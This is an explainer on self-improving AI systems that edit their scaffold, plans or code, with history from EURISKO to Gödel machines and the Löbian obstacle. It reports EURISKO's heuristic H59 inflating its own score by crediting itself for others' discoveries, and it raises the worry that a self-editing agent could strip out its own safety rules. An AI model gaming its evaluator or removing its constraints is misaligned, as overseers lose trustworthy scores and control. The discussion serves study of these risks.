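# Self-improving AI systems that change their code, plans and knowledge instead of their weights

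## What can change while the weights stay fixed

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to itself that raise its later performance. Most such systems today are built around a large language model. They can change the model itself through further training, or they can change the software, instructions and stored information around it. If only the surroundings change, the model stays exactly as its developer released it, but the system as a whole may still work quite differently than it did at first.

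Research on both routes is young. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them appeared in 2026. Their search favoured recent work, so the true share is probably lower. The vocabulary is still unsettled, so it helps to define a few terms first.

### Model and scaffold

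A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A computer picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this until it has an answer. Training sets the formula's billions of numbers, called weights, which then determine how the model responds to any given input. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while the rest of the system changes. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can use a solution it found yesterday only if something outside the model saved it and puts it back into the input.

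That outside part is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. It consists of the prompts (standing instructions sent with each request), tools, memory and control code around a model. An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it take actions such as running code. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a bare model called once is not an agent, but it becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory.

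Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put this into a compact notation. At time $t$ the agent is a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. Inside the scaffold, $p$ is the prompts, $m$ the memory along with the rules for storing and looking things up, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools, and $g$ the remaining control logic, which includes scheduling and safety constraints. An update $U$ turns the present version into the next one. Slightly shortened, their formula is

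$$A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, S_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is a signal the agent produced by running: test results, the log of a failed attempt, a critique of that log, or a proposed edit. The subscript $1{:}t$ means the update may draw on every version so far, so it can return to an old one if the latest turns out badly. When only the scaffold $\Sigma$ changes, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$.

The signal has to come from the agent's own runs. It is not self-improvement when an engineer reads the logs and rewrites the prompt. In practice the distinction is less clear than in the formula, because much of $U$ is often ordinary code that people wrote and the agent cannot change, such as a rule that keeps whichever version scores highest.

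### One agent, three kinds of change

Imagine an agent that fixes bugs in the code of an online shop. Version $A_0$ has a frozen model, a one-line prompt, a tool for opening files, a tool for running commands and an empty memory. Its logs show that it wastes most of its time opening files one after another in search of the right function.

So it writes itself a file-search tool, a short program that takes a word and lists every line in the shop's code that contains it. This is a change of code, and the new scaffold is $\Sigma_1 = (p_0, m_0, \mathcal{T}_0 \cup \{\text{search}\}, g_0)$.

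The agent finds a different problem in the next batch of logs. Many of the fixes repaired a fault other than the one the customer had reported, so the agent decides to reproduce each bug before editing anything. It could add this change of plan as a sentence in the prompt $p$, but the model may overlook it in a long task. Adding it as a step in the control logic $g$ makes it compulsory, because the surrounding code will then not open a file for editing until a test has failed.

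Later the agent finds out that the shop stores prices in cents. It adds a note of this to $m$, which changes its knowledge but gives it no new ability or procedure. The model will have the fact in its context when it next reads the payment code. Unlike the search tool, the note can be false, or become false if someone rewrites the payment code.

After these updates the agent is $(\theta_0, \Sigma_3)$. Its weights are unchanged, so tests of the model alone would show no difference.

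The boundaries between code, plans and knowledge are blurry. The agent could store what it has learned about reproducing payment bugs as a script, a checklist, or a note on how the last attempt went. Ren and colleagues use the word "skill" for a named update that an agent keeps and reuses, wherever it is stored, which may even be in the weights. The form still affects how an update can be checked. A programmer can run tests on a script, but a checklist has to be judged over many tasks, and a note has to be compared with the facts.

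### Revising an answer, keeping a change, getting better at changing

Suppose the agent's first fix fails a test, and it reads the error message, tries again and succeeds. This improves only that one answer, though people do call it self-improvement. Ren and colleagues assign drafts, intermediate plans and working memory to a separate execution state, $X_t$, which the system normally throws away when the task ends, leaving the agent as it was before. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts an update only if its effect persists and changes how the agent acts.

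Revision is also less dependable than it sounds. Chen and colleagues cite an influential study by Huang and others, which found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make answers worse. In the example, the failing test provides much of the feedback needed for the revision.

A change counts as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond the task, as the search tool does. There must also be a way to judge whether the system got better. Chen and colleagues define "better" only relative to an evaluator, meaning the tests, scoring code or judge that decides how good a version is. For example, an agent whose evaluator counts closed bug reports will improve at closing reports, but not necessarily at fixing bugs.

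Self-improvement is recursive if it also makes the system better at producing its next improvement. The note about cents doesn't do this, but the search tool might incidentally, because the agent's scaffold is also code and the tool helps it find the part to edit. Ren and colleagues separate skills that act on the task from "meta-level" skills that act on the agent's own configuration, such as a routine for writing new tools. When the agent improves that routine, it changes the part of itself that makes the changes.

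A fairly direct way to test whether a new version is better than the old one at improving agents is to give both the same starting agent and budget, let each try to improve that agent, and compare the results. The new version could score higher at fixing bugs without being better at improving agents.

The test is hard to pass. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the company Weco AI with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target score or designing a better heuristic algorithm. In the outer loop, another agent proposes a rewrite of the research agent's code. Each rewritten agent gets the same budget per task, and the system scores its solutions on data the agent never saw. The system keeps a rewrite only if its average score beats the best so far. Over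 eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four other benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites.

That is good evidence of self-improvement, or at least of automated improvement. But the human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals. It ran on a stronger model than the agents it edited, and it stayed the same throughout the run. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the discovered agents in the outer role, it continued to produce rewrites that the system accepted. They couldn't tell whether it did the job better than the human-built agent, because both loops vary randomly and repeating the experiment is expensive. They call the loop recursive on the weaker ground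 that each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

Many others use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, people who work on software agents now apply it to loops that improve something outside a frozen model. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic uses the term much more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says it has not reached that point. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, so that no fixed outside standard remains.

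*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. That caution seems right, given how many meanings "self-improvement" has. On their reading of the evidence, systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

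### Why leave the weights alone

Speed and cost are the obvious reasons to edit the scaffold instead of the weights. Updating weights takes substantial computing power and, as Ren and colleagues note, usually takes longer, while a scaffold edit may be a few lines of text that take effect on the next run. Testing whether the edit helped reduces the saving, however. In Weco's experiment, testing each candidate cost much more than proposing it.

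People can also read scaffold edits. Someone can look at the new search tool, or the sentence about reproducing bugs, and object to it, which they couldn't do with a list of several million slightly altered weights. The edits are easy to reverse too, since restoring the old file restores the old agent, although it does not undo what the agent did in the meantime. And many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that customers use them through the provider's interface without direct access to the weights, so most people outside the companies that train these models can directly change only the scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues ran their agents on two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and held the model fixed within each loop.

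Retraining produces what Ren and colleagues describe as stable, global changes in how a model represents things and generalises, while scaffold changes depend more on context. The note about cents helps in one shop's code, whereas training on many repositories could make the model better at reading any code, without taking up room in the prompt. On one view, the frozen weights also limit what any scaffold can get out of the model.

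In one system, changing the scaffold improved performance more than training the model did. The system, described in the technology site TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026), first evolved only the scaffold and then trained the model alongside it. The scaffold changes alone brought an average gain of 14.5% on benchmarks that include simulated household tasks, general-assistant questions and real software bugs. Training the model as well added a further 4.7%, so the scaffold changes had not captured all the available improvement.

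Further training can make a model worse at earlier tasks, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses SEAL, a 2025 system in which a model writes the data for its own further training. SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated. Adding a tool to a folder leaves the other tools intact, though a growing collection of notes can cause confusion.

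Whether an agent's weights stay fixed depends on the permissions its builder gives it. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model works in a programming session for up to 30 rounds, with tools for examining its own weights and its internal activity on right and wrong answers. It then writes a program that constructs a change to those weights, and the altered model makes the next edit. The process looks much like a coding agent working on its scaffold, except that the model edits its weights $\theta$.

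### Where the safety concern came from

The worry about machines that improve machines is older than any of these systems. In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician Irving John Good (1959) argued that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Good thought that this might end in a utopia or in the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Three years later, Good (1962) described the procedure as educating a machine, teaching it how it is built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

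The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote this claim often leave out the condition. Good still favored building the machine, and opens the paper's abstract by asserting that human survival depends on building it early.

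Good's argument needs only a machine that designs another machine. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) instead describes a "seed AI", which is designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky divides any improving process into an improver and the content it improves. Human culture is weakly self-improving on this account, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge while the brains doing the work stay roughly constant. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content make the improver more intelligent.

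A frozen model that fills its memory with useful notes seems weakly self-improving in this sense. An agent that rewrites the tools and procedures it uses to make its next edits is harder to classify, because it changes part of its improver but not the weights. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to supply nearly all the early progress, and he saw recursive self-improvement as a consequence of building an intelligent system, not a shortcut to one.

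This raises two worries. The first is that the system could improve itself too fast, though seven accepted rewrites in eight days is not an explosion. The second is that if each version writes the next, the aims and limits people built into the first have to survive every rewrite. Yudkowsky observed that once an AI improves one of its components, humans are no longer the whole cause of that component. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement, takes up this problem in its purest form. The bug-fixing agent has a more ordinary version of it, because its rule against deleting customer records is stored in $p$ or $g$, where it also writes its changes of plan. An update with permission to improve those parts can also remove the rule.

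## Early programs that edited their own rules and plans

The first programs that changed themselves contained no trained model. They consisted of explicit rules and procedures, so a person could read every change they made. The programs differed most in how a person or some mechanism judged whether a change was good.

### Keeping a plan for next time

STRIPS was a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It stored the conditions each action required and the changes each action caused, and it searched for a sequence of actions that led to a goal. At first it solved every problem from scratch. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson added a way to save finished plans and reuse them.

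Suppose the robot goes from room 1 to room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. STRIPS replaces the particular rooms, door and box with parameters. It gives each occurrence its own parameter, because the robot's starting room and the box's destination may have been the same only by chance. It then rechecks what each action requires and makes some parameters match again, because the box must be in the room the robot enters. The resulting plan covers fetching any box from a neighbouring room and pushing it into any room next to that one.

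STRIPS stores this plan in a "triangle table", which records the earlier effects each action depends on. The table lets STRIPS extract only the useful part of a plan. It can then use the whole plan or a part of it as a single action, called a macro-operator, in later problems.

Soar, a general problem-solving program, learns in a similar way. It runs on if-then rules, and when they don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subproblem and searches for an answer. It then identifies which facts from before the search led to the answer, and writes a new rule with those facts as the conditions and the answer as the action. This process, called chunking, lets Soar skip the search when the same situation comes up again, because the new rule fires instead. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1986) showed that chunking could also produce macro-operators, so Soar needed no separate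 mechanism for them.

Neither system has to test a new macro or rule by experiment, because the macro or rule summarises reasoning the program has already done. The changes therefore take little computation and are fairly safe, but they only make the program faster at problems it could in principle already solve. If the program's description of a door is wrong, a stored plan based on it is wrong too.

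### AM and the short programs of mathematics

Douglas Lenat wanted a program that could discover things he had not put into it. His program AM, which he finished as a doctoral project in 1976, started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next and what counts as interesting. It kept a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. Heuristics carried out the top task, often by creating a new concept, and other heuristics rated the result.

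Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructed how this led to prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic made the overlap a new concept. Some factorisations of numbers consist of exactly two factors, so AM made these a concept. It then looked at which numbers factor that way and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes. The sums appeared to cover the even numbers, which led AM to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

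The step that produced numbers is less impressive when examined closely. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and a looser one for whether they had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a way to convert lists to a standard form, so that two lists would have the same length exactly when their standard forms were equal. It found one by replacing every element with the same symbol, T, so a list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". As Haase points out, AM had only a special kind of list, and Lenat connected it with the idea of quantity. CANONIZE recognised just a few ways of grouping lists and could do nothing with its own output, so AM used it only once.

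In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained why his program AM worked at first and then stopped working. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a new definition that also makes sense. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so small, random-looking edits often produced another real idea. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew to half a page and the edits mostly produced junk.

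### How EURISKO made new heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to let the program discover heuristics as well. He first let AM-style heuristics edit one another, with terrible results. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, some longer than a page, and almost any change broke them.

In EURISKO, begun in 1976, Lenat spread each heuristic over dozens of small labelled fields called slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, and another held a more careful test. Others held the code for defining new concepts, proposing conjectures or printing a message. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce working heuristics again. Heuristics had the same format as every other concept, so any heuristic that worked on concepts could also work on heuristics.

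In EURISKO, concepts and heuristics had scores, called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. For example, the Worth of an energy gun as a weapon in a war game fell from 500 to 100 as simulated ships carrying it kept losing to heavily armoured ones. A second score, for how useful the gun's entry had been to the program's own work, fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little from it. Other things being equal, EURISKO preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth.

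Lenat follows one heuristic, H12, through a complete cycle:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so EURISKO added that task to its list.
2. A further heuristic found that H12's quick relevance test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy with OR instead.
3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it.
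4. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another said never to change the main connective in any slot.
5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how it did. The AND rule survived, as did a variant of one other.

By the definition in the previous section, this is small-scale recursive self-improvement, because the surviving rules change how the program makes its next heuristics. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 interesting, but only eleven of those were valuable new heuristics. None of the eleven was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

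EURISKO did worse when it changed its own code. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop as concepts so that EURISKO could improve it, but every attempt introduced bugs. EURISKO also found that Lisp's fast equality test, EQ, could sometimes replace the slower EQUAL, and made the swap throughout its code. A few swaps helped, but most were errors. Lenat concluded that random changes usually break a large program, and that EURISKO succeeded only with code already divided into small pieces of known purpose.

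### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing.

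One rule was that the best choice was usually close to an extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships permitted, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. It also included a tiny ship that was very hard to hit, an idea that came from a simulation in which one side's lifeboat happened to survive round after round.

EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, though nobody on the project had played the game before. A typical opponent had about 20 ships. In the first exchange, it sank 15 of EURISKO's ships and lost five of its own, and at that rate EURISKO's larger fleet would win easily. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

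These wins are good evidence that the designs worked, since neither Lenat nor the program judged them, but they are weaker evidence about naval warfare. When a ship lost crew, the rules cut its crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Lenat called such finds loopholes and didn't object to them, because the goal was to win the tournament.

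### A heuristic that credited itself

Loopholes in EURISKO's own scoring were more of a problem. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not tell why it scored so highly until he watched it run and saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a highly rated conjecture.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to stop, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not change. Modern agents that can edit their own tests raise the same difficulty. Another heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and recommended deleting them. Luckily, it was also machine-made and was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

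### How much of it was Lenat

About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through EURISKO's output, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the scores of those he liked. He credited the first tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs, and he caught bad rules that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

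Nobody could check that split. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had already complained that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were obscure, which made it a poor base for further research. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up experiments that would have explained its successes and failures. Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown did try to explain them in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, but Lenat was analyzing his own program. The missing experiment was to run EURISKO with and without the regular culling and compare the fleets.

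It may now be possible. Lenat later said that he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. After his death, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both were in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, along with files for Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs under a revived Lisp system.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

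H59 could gain unearned credit because EURISKO's rules assigned credit to one another. Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, published with Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering in *Machine Learning* in 1997, assigns credit using only a clock and a running total of reward. The learner picks each instruction from a table of probabilities, and some instructions change the table itself. Before each change, the learner saves the old values, the time and the total reward so far.

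Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. At each checkpoint the algorithm requires

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}.$$

Reward must have come in faster since the first change than over the learner's whole life, and faster since each later change than since the change before it. If not, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

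Say a learner has earned 50 points by hour 100, when it makes change A. By hour 200 it has 130 points and makes change B. At hour 300 it has 190. The averages are then:

- over its whole life, 190/300 = 0.63 points an hour
- since A, (190 − 50)/200 = 0.70
- since B, (190 − 130)/100 = 0.60

The last figure should be the highest and isn't, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because the average since A, 0.70, is higher than the lifetime average, 0.63. It may still undo A later. If the total is only 240 at hour 500, the average since A is 190/400, or 0.475, which is below the lifetime average of 0.48, so the algorithm undoes A too.

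The time the learner spends experimenting is counted, so a way of learning that wastes time scores worse. A change also gets credit for what happens after later changes, so one that helps the learner make better changes can be kept for that reason. The weakness of the test is that it doesn't show why reward rose or fell. If the task got harder at hour 300, A may not have caused the drop in reward. This algorithm relies on the record so far, whereas Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine requires a proof that a change will help.

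### Growing from a seed

AERA, developed by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, stores what it learns as many small models that it can run. Each model links one pattern of events to another that follows it. For example, AERA can run a model forwards to predict that an answer will follow a question, or backwards to plan to ask a question to get an answer. Each model therefore serves as code, plan and knowledge. When a prediction fails, or something useful happens that no model predicted, AERA searches recent events for a pattern that would explain it and creates a new model. It tracks how often each model is right and stops using those that do badly.

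The process starts from a hand-written seed, which contains the first models and the top-level goals. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a demonstration from a European project on humanoids that learn social skills by observation. The system watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling, following their words and gestures. It then took part in such interviews itself, with a person in the other role. The seed contained no grammar, so the system had to learn sentence structure and turn-taking by watching people. This is hard to learn that way, but the demonstration covered a single, narrow setting, and the designers had chosen the goals.

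"Bounded" refers to limits that the designers set in advance. AERA can add and drop models, but it does not rewrite the engine that creates and runs them, and the goals and constraints in the seed direct its learning. Processor time is also limited, and a scheduler gives it first to the reasoning that matters most for current goals. This design is more cautious than EURISKO's, which at first left everything open to change. It still depends on the learned models, because a constraint against interrupting people, for instance, works only if the system can recognise an interruption.

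### What people still had to judge

People set the standard of success for all these programs. Designers supplied the goals and action descriptions for STRIPS and Soar, and wrote AERA's top-level goals into its seed. The success-story algorithm could undo a bad change without help, but someone had to decide what earned reward. AM rated its own concepts with heuristics Lenat had written, and he then decided which concepts amounted to mathematics.

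EURISKO did more of its own judging than the other programs, since it could write new rules for rating its work, but it was also the one that needed a person to review its results every 12 hours of running. In the game Traveller, simulated battles provided a reliable outside check because the rules determined the winner. Elementary mathematics had no such contest, so Lenat had to inspect the concepts EURISKO rated as interesting to confirm that they were.

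## Changing code only after a proof, and whether goals survive

The success-story algorithm judges a change only after the learner has used it for a while, which is too late if the change does lasting damage. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. The design is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

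### What the machine contains

The starting program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, even a poor one, that acts in the world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for better code while the problem solver works.

The machine's goal is a formula, called its utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right].$$

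Here $s$ is everything in the machine's memory, including its own code, and $Env$ is the state of the world. $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the world might respond, weighted by how likely each one is. Searching for proofs uses up part of the machine's life, so the formula also accounts for the time spent searching.

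The machine needs axioms, or starting assumptions, before it can prove anything about $u$. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

- hardware axioms, for how each instruction changes the memory
- reward axioms, for what earns reward and what actions cost (for example, the total rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11")
- environment axioms, for what the designer knows about how the world responds
- the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation
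- initial-state axioms, which describe the machine's own starting code
- utility axioms, which state the formula $u$

A program can contain a full description of itself, as in the familiar exercise of writing a program that prints its own code.

The proof searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines or recording what is currently in memory, so it can't slip in an invalid step. It also writes a candidate replacement for the machine's code. The machine runs the replacement only if the last line of the proof has this form:

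$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)].$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time $t_1$, the replacement takes over, and if it is 0, the present program carries on. The $\oplus$ sign means "the same memory, except for this bit". The inequality therefore compares switching at $t_1$ with keeping the present program, which would continue to search.

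The machine only has to prove which value is larger, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one routine in the proof searcher. If the machine will run for a long time, it may be able to prove that the speedup is worth the brief time the change takes, even without knowing the exact gain.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", meaning that running the replacement now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The replacement need not be the best possible program. If the searcher were likely to find something much better next week, that prospect would add to the value of waiting, and the machine would be unable to prove that switching now is better. The value of switching also includes the effects of any later rewrites the replacement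 makes to itself.

The theorem assumes that the designer can write the goal as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. For a rewrite to help in practice, the axioms must also be true. For example, an axiom that a robot's battery never runs flat is consistent but false, and a machine relying on it could prove that a rewrite is worth making even though the new code would leave the robot stranded.

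The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove some true statements about arithmetic. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing time. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. This reply is not quite convincing, because people often try out a change and keep it even though they can't prove it is good.

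Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that any automatic check faces a similar trade-off if it always has to reach a verdict. They construct a proposed program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help, and neither does asking it only to find one improvement on a list. A Gödel machine avoids bad approvals by letting some searches go on forever.

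The guarantees hold again if the designer limits the number of candidates and how long each one runs, as ordinary tests do. But they then apply only to the score within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one.

### Why nobody has built a full version

One reason is the time the search can take. Schmidhuber's starting searcher gives each proof technique a share of the computing time, and longer techniques get much smaller shares. With 20 possible instructions, a technique of 50 instructions gets one part in $20^{50}$, or about $10^{65}$. Finding its proof could take roughly $10^{65}$ times as long as running the technique. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than $10^{36}$ steps. The searcher could make itself faster, but it would first have to find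 a proof that doing so was worthwhile.

The optimality theorem holds for any starting searcher, so a builder could use a much better one. The axioms are a harder problem, because someone has to describe the hardware, which occasionally makes errors, and how the world will respond to the machine. Schmidhuber's answer is to put probabilities into the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that these probabilities are themselves assumptions, so proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

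That objection seems right for most of what an agent does. A proof that new code will increase an online shop's sales is reliable only if its assumptions about customers are true. Proofs in pure mathematics don't have this weakness. For example, an agent could prove, without knowing anything about the shop, that a faster sorting method always gives the same output as the old one.

Schmidhuber has since co-authored a more practical approach, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, with Wang, Piękos and colleagues. It approximates the ideal with coding agents that edit their own code and use tests instead of proofs.

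### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

Even with true axioms and plenty of computing power, a problem arises when the new program will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose the online shop's bug-fixing agent acts only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that the action will leave customer records intact. It is considering a faster successor with the same rule and formal system.

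1. The agent doesn't yet know what the successor will do, so it can't check each action. It needs a general proof that anything the successor does will leave the records intact.
2. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor acts only after finding a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
3. It still has to get from "$T$ proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe". For that it must prove, inside $T$, that $T$'s own proofs about safety are correct.
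4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks this step. $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$" only if $T$ can already prove $X$.
5. The agent would therefore have to prove for itself that each action is safe, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Suppose $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$". Let $L$ be the sentence "if $T$ proves $L$, then $X$". If $T$ proved $L$, it could also prove that $T$ proves $L$, and the two together would give a proof of $X$. This reasoning can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $X$". Combined with the starting assumption, this gives "if $T$ proves $L$, then $X$", which is $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, and therefore $X$. If $T$ could prove "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$" for every $X$, it could prove "0 = 1" and would be inconsistent.

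*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't confirm that even its present reasoning is sound, so the trouble does not come from the successor being smarter. It also arises outside systems for doing mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, for much the same reason.

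Some rewrites may avoid the obstacle. If a new proof searcher produces the same proofs as the old one but faster, the agent can compare the two programs without deciding whether the proved statements are true. The obstacle matters most when the successor will make decisions that the agent hasn't already made.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker system, which $T$ can often prove sound, so that an agent using $T$ can approve it. But that successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power.

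An agent can also trust its future versions too easily. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a "procrastination paradox" in which an agent has to press a button eventually, but any day will do. Today's version can prove that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. If it accepts such proofs, it concludes that it can leave the button alone today. Every later version can reason the same way, so none ever presses it.

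Another remedy is to limit which parts of its code the agent may rewrite. Lenat did something similar when he gave EURISKO a small layer it couldn't change. A further remedy is to weaken the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

An agent could also reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle the theorem creates but doesn't show that an agent would trust its successors.

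### Trusting a program without predicting its moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played chess as well as it did. But *Vingean reflection* explains that they could be confident it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

An agent that builds a smarter successor is in a similar position. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call reliable reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection. In the summary of their paper in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that a self-improving agent can reason about smarter successors only in general terms, because an agent that could predict their every move would already have to be as intelligent as they are. They think real agents are unlikely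 to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they studied proofs because these were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

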